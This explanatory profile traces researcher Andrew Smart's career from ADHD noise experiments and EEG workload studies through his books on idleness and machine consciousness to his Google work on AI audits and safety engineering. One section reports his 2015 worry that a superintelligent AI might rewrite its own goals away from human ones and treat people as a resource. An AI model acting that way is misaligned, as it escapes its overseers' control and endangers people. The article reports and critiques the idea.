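# Andrew Smart: from cognitive science and industry to responsible AI research at Google

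## Education, laboratory research and industry jobs

Andrew Smart is a researcher at Google who studies the social effects of machine learning and the governance of AI. Machine learning builds software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. A bank might, for example, fit a model to its past loans and use it to score new applicants. Smart works in responsible AI, the research and company practice meant to find and reduce the harms AI systems do to people and society. He has also written two popular science books and has been a doctoral student in philosophy since 2024.

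After two degrees at Lund University in Sweden, Smart analysed brain-imaging data at New York University, worked on aviation safety at Honeywell, and then held research jobs at the drug company Novartis and at Twitter before joining Google. The fullest account of this path is MINT Lab's *Andrew Smart*, a biography from the philosophy research group where he is a student, but it gives no dates. It lists his earlier industry employers as Twitter, Novartis and Honeywell Aerospace, apparently with the latest first. His publisher's undated author page, OR Books' *Andrew Smart*, supports that order because it places him first in New York and Minneapolis and later in Switzerland. Honeywell had a research laboratory in Minneapolis, and Novartis has its headquarters in Basel. The sequence is therefore fairly secure, but the years he spent with each employer are mostly unknown.

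### Lund and the noise experiment

Smart's master's degree is in cognitive science, the study of how minds take in, store and use information. The field draws on psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and computer science. In the author's note to Smart's first book, *Autopilot* (2013), OR Books lists a B.S. from Lund as well as the M.S., but gives no subject for the B.S. and no year for either degree. According to the note, he researched noise at Lund as a way to help children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) remember and concentrate.

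*Listen to the Noise* (Söderlund, Sikström and Smart, 2007) reported that white noise, a steady hiss with equal energy at every frequency, improved the memory performance of children with ADHD, although noise usually distracts people and these children are easier to distract than most. The noise worsened the performance of a control group without ADHD. The children were given simple commands to remember, such as "roll the ball" or "break the match", and afterwards recalled as many as they could. In one version of the task they acted out each command, which makes it easier to remember, and in the other they only took in the words. Both versions took place with and without noise.

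A year later, two of the three authors, Sikström and Söderlund, gave more of the statistics in *Why Noise Improves Memory in ADHD Children* (2008). The key test is for an interaction, meaning that noise changes performance differently in the two groups. They report a significant interaction when they excluded the children on medication, whose medication might have confounded the result (p = .023), and a stronger one when they included them (p = .006). The degrees of freedom imply a modest sample of 42 children, or 35 without the medicated ones, and the participants in *Listen to the noise* were all male.

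The paper explains the opposite effects by stochastic resonance, which occurs in systems that respond only above a threshold. A nerve cell, for example, fires only when its input is strong enough, so it misses a weak signal. Adding random noise sometimes pushes the total input over the threshold, most often when the signal is near its peak, so the cell's firing begins to follow the signal. Too much noise makes the cell fire at many other times as well, which hides the signal again. A graph of performance against noise is therefore shaped like an upside-down U.

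Sikström and Söderlund's Moderate Brain Arousal model explains both results through dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. According to the model, a child with a low background level of dopamine, as in ADHD, has too little noise inside the nervous system and needs more from outside to perform best. A child without ADHD already has enough internal noise, so the same added noise makes performance worse. The evidence for this mechanism was indirect because the experiment measured memory. Sikström and Söderlund left direct measurement of dopamine and neural activity to later work. They also describe two follow-up studies of ordinary schoolchildren, 32 in one and 51 in the other, in which weaker or less attentive pupils benefited more from the noise than strong pupils did.

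Smart was the third of three authors. The project was mainly Söderlund's, and he used the research for his doctorate at Stockholm University. The Swedish Research Council named only Söderlund and Sikström in its press release, *Noise is not a nuisance* (2007). In the release, Söderlund said the conclusions were "relatively easy to transfer to practical situations" such as the classroom.

Later research supports the 2007 pattern less firmly. The pattern holds on average, but the effect is modest and does not appear in every child or on every task. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis* (2024) covered 13 studies with 335 participants. White noise, or the deeper-sounding pink noise, gave young people with ADHD or similar symptoms a small gain on laboratory tasks, about a quarter of a standard deviation, while comparison groups without ADHD did slightly worse with noise. *Sensory white noise in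 clinical ADHD* (Söderlund, Hadjikhani and colleagues, 2024) found no overall effect in 43 diagnosed children, though the more inattentive ones improved and the more hyperactive ones got worse. *No Effects of Auditory and Visual White Noise on Oculomotor Control* (Jostrup, Claesdotter-Knutsson and colleagues, 2024), which Söderlund co-wrote, found no benefit on eye-movement tasks for 52 children with ADHD or 45 without it.

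### From brain imaging to measuring mental effort

Smart was a junior research scientist at New York University, where he analysed brain-imaging data from experiments on how the brain processes language. Neither MINT Lab nor OR Books names the laboratory or a paper from that time. One study from his work at Honeywell is on record.

Honeywell employed Smart in human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and err when using machines, which engineers apply to make the machines safer. Mental workload is a standard concern of the field because an overloaded pilot can miss a warning they would catch on a quiet flight. Asking pilots how busy they feel interrupts their work, so Honeywell's researchers had been trying to measure workload from physical signals instead. Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Real-time Cognitive State Classification in a Harsh Operational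 Environment*, tried this on a full platoon of 32 soldiers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, using heart recordings and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Smart was not an author of that study, but two of its authors, Santosh Mathan and Patricia Ververs, later wrote the next one with him.

Mathan, Smart and colleagues (2010), in *Towards an index of cognitive efficacy*, extended the approach from soldiers to patients. Some people find that their thinking is slower or less reliable after cancer treatment, a condition informally called "chemo brain". An ordinary test can miss part of the problem because two people may reach the same score with very different amounts of effort. Measuring effort would help tell them apart.

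Five brain cancer survivors and five breast cancer survivors took part. The researchers varied the workload by changing the complexity of a text and the time pressure on participants, then used software to sort the EEG recordings into high and low workload. The average accuracy was 0.84, whereas guessing would have given 0.50 if the two kinds of recording were equally common. Between 5 and 10 EEG channels were enough for accuracies above 0.80, which is useful because a cap with few sensors is quicker to fit and easier to wear. The most informative positions were over the left side of the brain, in temporal and frontal regions that play a major role in language.

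Ten people are enough to show that the method can work in cancer survivors, but too few to show how often it fails. If EEG were useless for one survivor in ten, a random sample of ten would include no such person about 35 per cent of the time. Five people with each cancer are also too few to compare the two groups, which could differ greatly because a brain tumour and its treatment affect the organ that produces the signal. The task used written text and the best sensor sites lay over language regions, so the software may have detected effort at reading in particular, and other kinds of mental work might need other sensors. Because the experiment included only survivors, it could not establish whether they work harder than healthy people at the same text.

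The project seems to have continued beyond these ten participants. In 2013 OR Books described Smart's recent work as using sensors to measure cognitive effort in cancer and stroke survivors. The 2010 paper, which lists the address of Honeywell's laboratories in Redmond, Washington, is the best evidence of when he worked for the company.

### Safety work and job titles

MINT Lab lists his work before Google as data science, medical device safety, clinical research, and safety engineering and human factors in aviation, without saying which employer each was for. The aviation work fits Honeywell Aerospace, and the device safety and clinical research fit Novartis, but that is an inference from what the companies do. None of his biographies mentions a particular cockpit system, medical device or Twitter product that he worked on. In the public record for these years, only the EEG study shows his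 human factors work in any detail. That work involved changing the demands on a person, measuring the response, and investigating how little equipment was needed.

Sources differ even on his job titles. MINT Lab uses "research scientist" for all three companies, while *Andrew Smart*, a profile on the staff-listing website The Org, gives more specific titles.

| Employer | MINT Lab | The Org |
|---|---|---|
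| New York University | Junior research scientist | Junior research scientist |
| Honeywell Aerospace | Research scientist | Human factors research scientist |
| Novartis | Research scientist | Human factors engineer |
| Twitter | Research scientist | User researcher |
| Google | Senior research scientist | Senior research scientist; sociotechnical researcher |

The Org is a secondary source and deserves less weight than the biography from his own research group. Its description of his Honeywell job has some support, since OR Books also called him a "human factors research scientist" in 2013. A human factors engineer at Novartis would plausibly have worked on the medical device safety that MINT Lab mentions. The Twitter title matters more for understanding his career, because a user researcher studies how people use a product, which is different from research on machine learning itself. No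 first-hand source establishes which description is more accurate.

### Google and the doctorate

None of the biographies gives the date he joined Google. He was there by January 2020, when a paper on internal audits of AI systems appeared with him among its Google authors.

In his Google Research profile, *Andrew Smart*, he says he works on machine learning fairness and the governance of AI in the Responsible AI Impact Lab. He is also interested in causality and in social ontology, the philosophical study of what social things such as races, institutions and money are. He connects both to the problem of estimating the risks of using machine learning where the stakes are high. The profile has not changed since at least September 2024, so the name of his team could be out of date. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026), a paper on what researchers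 mean when they try to make AI follow human values, still lists Google Research as his affiliation.

Smart has not finished his doctorate at the Australian National University. His panel chair, the philosopher Seth Lazar, directs the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which moved from that university to Johns Hopkins in the United States in January 2025. Lazar is also still a professor in Canberra. Lazar's curriculum vitae, published by the lab, lists Smart among the doctoral students whose panels he chairs at the Australian National University's School of Philosophy, with a start in 2024 and no year of completion. In March 2026 the lab still listed Smart among its PhD students.

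Google Research gave Lazar 10,000 US dollars in 2022 for work on the social ontology of large language models, and he held a part-time visiting post at Google for six months in 2025. MINT Lab gives no thesis title for Smart. It describes philosophy as his "first love" and finishing a PhD in it as a lifelong goal, and says he hopes to get philosophers of technology and Google's technologists to work together more.

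## Two books on idleness and machine consciousness

While working in industry, Smart published two books for general readers with OR Books. In *Autopilot: The Art and Science of Doing Nothing* (2013) he argues that constant busyness harms the mind. In *Beyond Zero and One: Machines, Psychedelics, and Consciousness* (2015) he asks whether a robot could have an LSD trip and proposes a digital version of the drug to make superintelligent machines safer.

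### Autopilot and the resting brain

The default mode network is a set of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. It is more active when a person is awake but idle than when they are working on a demanding task. In a 2014 Reddit question session, excerpted in OR Books' *Latest News*, Smart said that researchers had discovered the network by accident about 15 years earlier, while people lay daydreaming in a brain scanner.

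Smart recommends idleness on the basis of this finding. According to Carlyle (2016), in *Andrew Smart, Autopilot*, he argues that the brain has an optimal level of default mode activity, that creativity depends on that level, and that the only way to reach it is to lie back and let go of every task. On Reddit, Smart extended the claim to health, saying that working all the time suppresses the default mode network, which over time leads to poor concentration, memory loss and less creativity.

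The finding about brain activity is well established, but it does not show that idleness is good for anyone. The scanner experiments compare a short rest with a short task. To show a benefit, researchers would also have to compare people's creativity or health after more and less idleness. Carlyle's main criticism is that Smart never links the brain activity to such a benefit.

Some of Smart's supporting arguments for idleness are weak. In the second chapter he cites estimates that the brain uses as much as 90 per cent of its energy on ongoing activity, whatever a person is doing. If the brain spends that energy during work as well as rest, the figure is not a reason to rest. He also writes that the brain seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, by which things left alone become disordered, because the default mode network grows more organised when a person relaxes. But the law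 applies to systems cut off from their surroundings. A brain takes in fuel from the blood and gives off heat, so it can become more ordered without breaking the law.

He also brings in his own noise experiment at Lund, but it does not fit the argument well. White noise made the children without ADHD perform worse, so the experiment is a poor basis for advice to everyone. External white noise also differs from the brain's spontaneous activity, which neuroscientists used to dismiss as "noise".

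Research on incubation, the effect of setting a problem aside and returning to it later, comes closer to a direct test. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod pooled 117 studies in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (2009) and found that a break helps on average, especially on tasks that call for many different ideas. Demanding work during the break reduced the benefit, as Smart would expect. But on word puzzles that need a sudden insight, an easy task during the break helped more than rest did. These findings support taking breaks from hard problems, but not Smart's stronger claim that people need to do "really and truly nothing", and they offer little evidence about the effects of years of overwork.

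Smart told his Reddit readers that busyness does harm, citing a study he did not name in which checking email 30 to 40 times an hour lowered people's IQ by ten points. Even if the figure is right, it measures the effect of interruption rather than busyness, and several hours of undisturbed work might fix the problem as well as an afternoon of idleness would.

### The politics of doing nothing

*Autopilot* also attacks the culture of work. An employer sent Smart on a course in Six Sigma, a statistical method for reducing defects, and he compares his instructor to a newly converted religious fanatic. In passages that Carlyle quotes, he complains that the rush for money, status and gifted children suppresses "our brain's natural ability to make meaning out of experience". He also suggests that people might best improve society and politics by working far less, through "idleness, absenteeism,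 laziness, and non-industriousness".

This is hard to square with his claim that rest makes people more creative and productive. If he is right, a company could schedule idleness to raise its output, and the practice would threaten no one. The critic Evgeny Morozov noticed the paradox in his Slate review of the book, remarking that by Smart's logic one way to subvert modern capitalism is to get busy (quoted in Seenthis' *Lifehacking is just another way to make us work more*). The political case might be stronger without the neuroscience, since people can want shorter hours whether or not free time improves their thinking.

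CNN, Forbes, the BBC and the public broadcasters of Australia and New Zealand all covered the book or interviewed Smart, according to its publisher, OR Books. The publisher picked out favourable notices, but even among these, The New Republic's writer described the brain research as "still controversial" and joked about taking a long time to finish the book because of all the breaks.

### Computationalism and its critics

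*Beyond Zero and One* mainly argues against computationalism, the view that the mind is a kind of computation. On this view, a brain has a mind because of the steps by which it processes information, so a computer that ran through the same steps would have a mind too. Smart writes, "I do not necessarily believe it," in *The Electric Turing Acid Test*, an essay he adapted partly from the book for Vice's technology site Motherboard.

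Judging by reader reviews of *Beyond Zero and One* on Goodreads, one of his reasons comes from the philosopher John Searle, who distinguishes facts that depend on an observer from facts that do not. A banknote is money only because people treat it as money, whereas a mountain has its mass whatever anyone thinks. Computation depends on an observer too, because engineers decide which of a computer's voltages count as 0 and which as 1. But a person in pain feels it whether or not anyone interprets what their brain is doing, so, the argument goes, computation alone cannot explain consciousness. According to one reader, Smart concludes that even computers do not really "compute", though he leaves open the possibility that consciousness might emerge in them.

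Smart also draws on hardware faults. A voltage can stick between the levels for 0 and 1, and one part of a machine may then read it as 0 while another reads it as 1. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, and it can defeat the systems meant to correct errors. Clegg (2016), in a review titled *Beyond Zero and One*, thought this was a good answer to futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, who promise that true AI will arrive soon and run smoothly. It is a weaker answer to computationalism, because brains also break down, and a machine that sometimes fails might still think when it works.

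Computationalists have a reply to the argument from observers. The fullest recent version of this reply, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), appeared after *Beyond Zero and One*. It accepts that a lookup table does not become conscious just because somebody maps its entries onto a mind. But a running machine also has a causal organisation that does not depend on how people label it. If one voltage had been different, others would have changed in definite ways. If consciousness depends on that sort of organisation, and a machine has it, then being made of silicon does not rule out the machine's being conscious. Searle's distinction does not count against this position. However, the reply cannot show that consciousness depends on causal organisation rather than on, say, the chemistry of living cells.

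That dispute is still open. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) describes the line between simulating consciousness and having it as "unsettled". *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that even if computationalism is true, that would not settle whether today's AI could be conscious, because the right kind of computation might have to be analogue and present systems are digital.

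### Hallucination and the Turing-Acid Test

Smart connects LSD with machine minds through a claim about perception. In an excerpt from *Beyond Zero and One* (OR Books), he describes how the mountaineer Reinhold Messner was descending Nanga Parbat with his brother in 1970 when a third, phantom climber seemed to join them. Lack of oxygen, schizophrenia and LSD can all produce such experiences, and Smart infers that these experiences share a mechanism with normal perception. "What if our everyday waking experience is itself a hallucination?" he asks. He finds the same idea in Immanuel Kant, who held that people know the world only as their minds construct it. Smart thinks LSD lets people notice this construction.

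Both of his critical reviewers object to this step. Clegg accepts that the brain assembles what people see, but points out that they agree far too well about apples and cliffs for perception to be merely subjective. Carlyle (2016), in *Andrew Smart, Beyond Zero and One*, disputes Smart's claim that a schizophrenic person's hallucinations are no less true to reality than ordinary perception, because the same brain processes create both. Smart's conclusion does not follow, because the same process can produce both accurate and false perceptions, just as a smoke alarm can use the same circuit to make the same noise for a fire or a fault. Messner perceived both his brother and a third climber, but only his brother was on the mountain.

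Smart then uses computationalism against its supporters. If the mind is a computation, then a simulation of it is also a computation, and so a real mind. LSD changes minds, so it should change this one, "otherwise it is not an artificial mind". A machine passes the Turing test if people cannot tell its conversation from a human being's. Smart therefore proposes a harder version, the Turing-Acid Test, in which the machine must also be able to take an acid trip. He returned to the idea in Skeptiko's *Andrew Smart, AI, Consciousness, Turing Test* (2021), a podcast interview, asking "how you would engineer a system that could be perturbed by LSD?"

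A computationalist can accept the challenge fairly easily. LSD acts mainly by binding to one type of serotonin receptor on nerve cells. A programmer could simulate this binding in a sufficiently detailed model of a brain, and if computationalism is true, the simulated person would trip. An AI with a different design would have no such receptors, but that does not prove that it has no mind. People who take a drug that blocks the receptor before taking LSD barely respond to it, yet they remain conscious and intelligent.

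Passing the test would also prove little. Smart borrows a list of signs of a peak psychedelic experience from researchers who treated alcoholism with LSD in the 1960s. It includes a sense of unity, the transcendence of time and space, awe, and difficulty putting the experience into words. A machine could convincingly report all of these without feeling anything, so the test has the same weakness as the original Turing test.

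The proposal also relies on an account of LSD that has become less secure. Smart wrote that hallucinogens let the brain enter "a much wider repertoire of dynamic states". This is close to the entropic brain hypothesis, which DoubleBlind's *The Heated Debate Over How Psychedelics Work in the Brain* (2026) describes as the leading explanation, though one complicated by new research. He added that the network which normally makes sense of the self "disintegrates" on the drug. He probably meant the default mode network. If so, he was recommending the breakdown of the same network that he had urged readers of *Autopilot* to keep "robust and coherent".

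### LSD for superintelligent machines

In 2015 Smart took the danger of advanced AI seriously. In the Motherboard essay he repeated the forecast that human-level machines would probably arrive by 2100 and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, producing machines far beyond human ability. He most feared a superintelligence that was a zombie, the philosophers' term for a being that behaves like a person but has no inner experience. He thought it might rewrite its own goals until they no longer matched human ones, and treat people as a resource. He takes a different position in his later papers, including his 2026 criticism of value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.

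His remedy was to make the machine conscious. He argued that consciousness lets people improvise in situations for which they have no habit or instinct, and that a conscious machine might also recognise other minds and become reluctant to hurt them. He admitted that consciousness alone would not be enough, since the members of ISIS were conscious too, so he proposed that the machine also have a psychedelic experience. He quoted the psychiatrist Stanislav Grof, who believed that psychedelics, properly used, bring "reverence for life" and a capacity for peaceful cooperation, and he ended by suggesting that the spiritual awareness of such machines "might be our only real hope for survival".

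The plan could easily make matters worse. Smart wagered that a zombie AI would remain limited, brilliant in restricted domains but helpless with a new kind of problem. If so, making it conscious would remove a limit that gives people some protection, and their safety would then depend entirely on the machine being kind. The wager is also hard to test. AI systems have become far more adaptable since 2015, but someone who shares Smart's view can always take that adaptability as a sign that they have become conscious. Clegg adds that most activity in the human brain is unconscious, and that Smart does not explain why a strong AI would have to be different.

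LSD also does not reliably make people kinder. As Carlyle notes, Smart himself observed that Steve Jobs, who valued his LSD experience highly, combined spirituality with "brutal capitalist instincts". Trace Reddell, the most detailed critic on Goodreads, adds that trips can be dull or terrifying and have inflated egos as well as dissolved them. Any benefit may also depend on feelings that a person already has and a machine might lack.

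Smart did not explain how to give a machine LSD. The closest example in his essay is Google's "inceptionism" of 2015, in which engineers ran image-recognition software in reverse so that it filled pictures with the objects it had learned to detect. The results looked psychedelic, but he said that real LSD for AI would have to go "far deeper".

Goodreads users have been kinder to the book than the reviewers, with 84 of 116 ratings at four or five stars. One reader welcomed it as a counterweight to AI hype, better researched on how computers work than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writing on superintelligence. That praise is generous, given the errors reviewers found. Clegg noted that Smart describes IBM's Watson as having "80 teraflops of memory", although teraflops measure speed, and Carlyle corrected his statement that Kurt Gödel used binary numbers to prove his incompleteness theorem.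 Carlyle also called the central idea "a speculation too far". Smart hoped to pursue the idea as research. According to Reddell, he used a footnote in the book to appeal for funding after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, had declined to pay for the work.

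## Auditing and safety engineering at Google

Much of Smart's research at Google applies safety methods from aviation and medical devices to AI. He had worked in aviation at Honeywell and on medical devices, probably at Novartis. Companies in these industries, unlike most software companies, have to look for ways a product could hurt someone before they sell it, and they keep records that an inspector can follow.

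### An audit before release

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed internal algorithmic audits, in which employees of the company building an AI system check it in a structured way before release. Journalists and academics were already auditing AI from outside. One audit had found that face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But outsiders usually test a product after its release, and they see only its outputs, because companies often protect their models and training data as trade secrets. Companies could examine their own systems earlier and in more depth, but they had little guidance beyond general statements of ethical principles.

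Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Smart contributed equally to the paper, and the seven other authors all worked at Google. According to Raji's curriculum vitae, she was a student researcher there from June 2018 to November 2019, paired with the Ethical AI team. She did this work as a fellow of the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. Her co-authors included Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Ben Hutchinson. In 2019 Raji and these three had helped to devise model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

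The framework borrows from three industries. Aerospace contributes checklists, a method of ranking possible failures, and traceability, which links each design decision to the requirement behind it. Medical device makers must define a product's intended use, which determines how strict its controls are. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant is in the highest. Similarly, an algorithm that is harmless for finding cats in photographs might be dangerous for finding tumours. Device makers also keep a design history file, which records how they designed, tested and changed the product. Finance contributes the internal auditor, an employee with free access to the company's people and records.

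The audit has five stages, and each produces documents that go into a final report.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Examine the product's purpose and whom it could affect | Ethical review; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify the people involved, interview staff and start listing possible failures | Stakeholder map; field study of the engineering work |
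| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and find the gaps | Design checklist; model cards; datasheets on the training data |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and plan repairs with the engineers | Final risk analysis; mitigation plan; design history file; summary report |

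Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an imaginary consultancy whose client wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. At first the worst outcome seems to be a disappointed customer, but during mapping the auditors realise that the booth could exclude autistic people and people from cultures where a photograph calls for a serious face. Testing shows that it works less well for some under-represented groups. The booth also collects images of faces, which raises a privacy problem. The consultancy could respond by retraining the model on more varied faces, turning the smile trigger off by default, and telling customers how their pictures are stored.

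A second client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could help break up a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death. The audit might lead the consultancy to cancel the project, but the paper gives no rule for when to do so. It leaves to future standards how nearly equal a system's error rates must be across groups before the company can release it.

### Ranking the failures

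In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the ranking method from aerospace, analysts list how each part can fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest-scoring failures first. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA on the ethical risks of AI products at this scale.

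The following scores for the photo booth are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera fires when nobody is smiling | 2 | 7 | 2 | 28 |
| The booth ignores the smiles of some groups | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |
| The booth keeps pictures it should delete | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |

The booth's unequal treatment of customers ranks first, largely because it is hard to detect: a customer whom the booth ignores may walk away. But the ranking depends on judgement. If an analyst considered this failure a minor nuisance and gave it a severity of 3, the result would be 120, and the stored pictures would rank first instead. For aircraft, engineers can often estimate likelihood from records of past failures, and most people agree that a crash is severe. Likelihood and severity are more open to dispute for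 social harms, so it matters who scores them. Under the framework, the ethical review should therefore include independent experts and members of marginalised groups.

### Can a company audit itself?

Raji and colleagues concede that a company's own auditors have an interest in its success and may hesitate to block a profitable product. They warn that audits could become "simply acts of reputation management". To guard against this, they recommend that auditors follow a fixed procedure and examine their own biases. They add that internal auditors' documents can help outside auditors, who would otherwise see only the finished product. They also argue that internal audits should be one check among several, as they are in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where regulators inspect companies too.

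The last part is the most convincing, but in 2020 AI had few regulators of that kind. The framework also does not oblige a company to show its documents to outsiders or to act on them, so it could help only a company that wanted to find its own mistakes.

Raji's later work is mostly about outside audits. From 2022 to 2025 she led a Mozilla Foundation team on open-source tools for auditing AI, and at Stanford's RegLab she has worked with legal scholars on how regulators could require audits. In 2023 she, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Joy Buolamwini published a chapter on credible third-party audits in a UNESCO book. This work continues the 2020 paper's argument that internal audits complement external ones.

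Smart and Hutchinson extended the record-keeping to data in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), written with Mitchell and others. They treat a dataset as a piece of engineering, with a document for each stage from the initial requirements to a maintenance plan. Developers often reuse datasets without knowing why they were built or what was left out.

### Hazards without a broken part

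FMEA starts from something that fails, but accidents can also happen when every part works as intended, because of how the parts interact. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for these hazards by examining how the parts of a system control one another. Those parts include people, teams and managers as well as machines.

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tried both methods on text-to-image models, which turn a written description into a picture. Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University led the analysis, with support from a part-time internship at Google Research, and Smart was the third author. The team examined three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters in a public demo, and a film-maker's use of the demo to plan a video. They drew on workshops with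 15 artists, interviews with eight people who worked on such models, and published sources.

The analysts began the STPA of the training data with the losses they wanted to prevent, such as a loss of diversity, quality or reputation. They then named hazards that could lead to these losses, for example a dataset with harmful content. Next they drew the control structure, a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. In their diagram, a responsible AI team sets requirements for a product team, which sets the automatic filters that clean the data.

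The analysts then asked how each of the main instructions in the diagram could be unsafe, whether missing, wrong or badly timed. If the responsible AI team sent its requirements too late, for instance, the product team could not build the necessary filters. The last step is to ask what might cause the unsafe instruction. The cause is often missing feedback. In the public demo, the product team might choose the wrong limits for the model because it never saw the results from the filter that checks finished images.

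The FMEA of the training data covered the filters one at a time, so it did not reveal the late message between two teams. Both methods caught the less obvious problem that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words, or words that only certain groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, and the model might then be unable to draw what artists from those groups ask for. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this problem discussed before.

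Across the three stages, the team listed 47 failures with FMEA and 47 unsafe instructions with STPA. The methods can therefore generate plausible problems, but the study did not test whether they work better than unstructured brainstorming. No one checked the lists against the later failures of a real product. The researchers did the analyses themselves, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They also did not analyze the model's internal structure, which is hard to divide into parts with separate functions, so any hazard that arises there would appear in the analysis only through its effects.

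### What practitioners said

Rismani had already asked people in the industry whether they would use these methods. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), on which Smart was again third author, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August that year. All 30 assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then asked how they might apply to a system the participant had assessed.

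Most participants welcomed the structure, because their existing reviews varied from project to project. They thought FMEA focused too little on the people around a system. STPA included those people, but one ethicist warned that its diagrams would be inadequate stand-ins for social life. Several doubted that either method could work for a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance. Others questioned the scores. One researcher said nobody could tell whether a future harm was 10 per cent or 90 per cent likely.

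The obstacles they described were mostly organisational. Companies rewarded product teams for launching, so a review that caused delay worked against the team's targets. Some companies let teams choose whether to have a review. Reviewers often lacked the power to act on what they found, and it could be unclear who was responsible for a dataset that several teams used. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person.

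These were first impressions after a very short introduction, and only two of the 30 were engineers, who would have to do much of the work. Still, the text-to-image study suggests that time is not the main obstacle. Each of its six analyses took Rismani 10 to 12 hours, so all six took less than two working weeks, not counting the workshops and interviews. A full analysis of a commercial product would take longer, but a large company could spare the time if its managers wanted the result.

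Smart studied the same obstacles with Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and Riitta Katila of Stanford University in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They interviewed about two dozen people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies' products. Their main finding was that company policy, daily practice and results did not match. Launches took priority, ethics did not fit the numerical targets that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. Workers who raised a problem took a personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group. The interviews cannot show how common this is across the industry, but they are consistent with the wider literature. Ruster's review of research on the subject, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists power to act and organisational culture among four common barriers.

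### Lessons from disasters

By 2024 Smart was applying this view to AI safety as a whole. He and several colleagues led a session at FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Stone reports in *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?* that they presented safety as a social, organisational and political challenge, and wanted the debate to reach beyond alignment and existential risk. The term "sociotechnical" in the title refers to a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that shape what it does.

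The fullest statement of this position is *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., July 2026), which compares AI development with the organisations behind famous disasters. Smart wrote it with R. Stuart Geiger, Abigail Jacobs and Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School in California who had also worked on the interview study. An earlier version, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2024), dealt with privacy.

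The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry for blaming drivers instead of its designs. AUC, the "area under the curve", measures how well a model separates two groups. If a model predicts which patients will fall ill, its AUC is the chance that it gives a random patient who falls ill a higher score than a random patient who stays well. Even a perfect AUC of 1 would not make the model safe, because somebody could use its predictions to deny people insurance.

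Kroll and colleagues name six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned. The first is that organisations underestimate risk, often because knowledge of it is scattered. Some engineers warned that the space shuttle Challenger's seals could fail in the cold, but their warnings did not stop the launch in 1986, and the shuttle exploded. AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety. The second lesson concerns incentives. Under business pressure, Boeing cut back safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX and did not tell pilots about important features of it, and fatal crashes followed.

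The third is permanent haste. The American submarine Scorpion sank after the Navy shortened its overhaul and left out safety work to return it to service sooner. Kroll and colleagues see the same danger in talk of an "AI race". The fourth is the suppression of bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank changed the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed.

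The fifth lesson is the principle behind STPA, that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. The last is that organisations pass responsibility down to whoever is nearest the accident. When an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise her. People are poor at watching a machine that usually works, so a human supervisor may be more useful for taking the blame than for preventing accidents.

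A weakness of the comparison is that investigators find ignored warnings and hurried work after disasters, but nobody looks as closely at the many organisations that have the same faults and never have a disaster. The cases therefore show how such faults can contribute to an accident, but not how much they raise its probability. Kroll and colleagues also reject concern about hypothetical future AI, a sharp change from the fear of superintelligence in Smart's 2015 book. This rejection fits awkwardly with safety engineering, which aims to find harms before they happen.

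Kroll and colleagues write that documents such as model cards can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they take from the accounting scholar Michael Power, and that hardly any research has tested whether such records make AI safer. They raise similar doubts about audits, which are relevant to Smart's own audit framework. The 2020 paper had already raised concerns about box-ticking, but it relied on a thorough process to persuade managers. The 2026 paper puts more weight on whether a bad result can stop a launch.

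The best example of how that could work is the "error budget" that Google's reliability engineers give each service, which is the amount of failure the company will accept. A service that may be down 0.1 per cent of the time has about 43 minutes a month. Once it has used them up, its team postpones new features. Managers can usually overrule this, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards. The system works because managers accept the limit before they know which launch it will delay.

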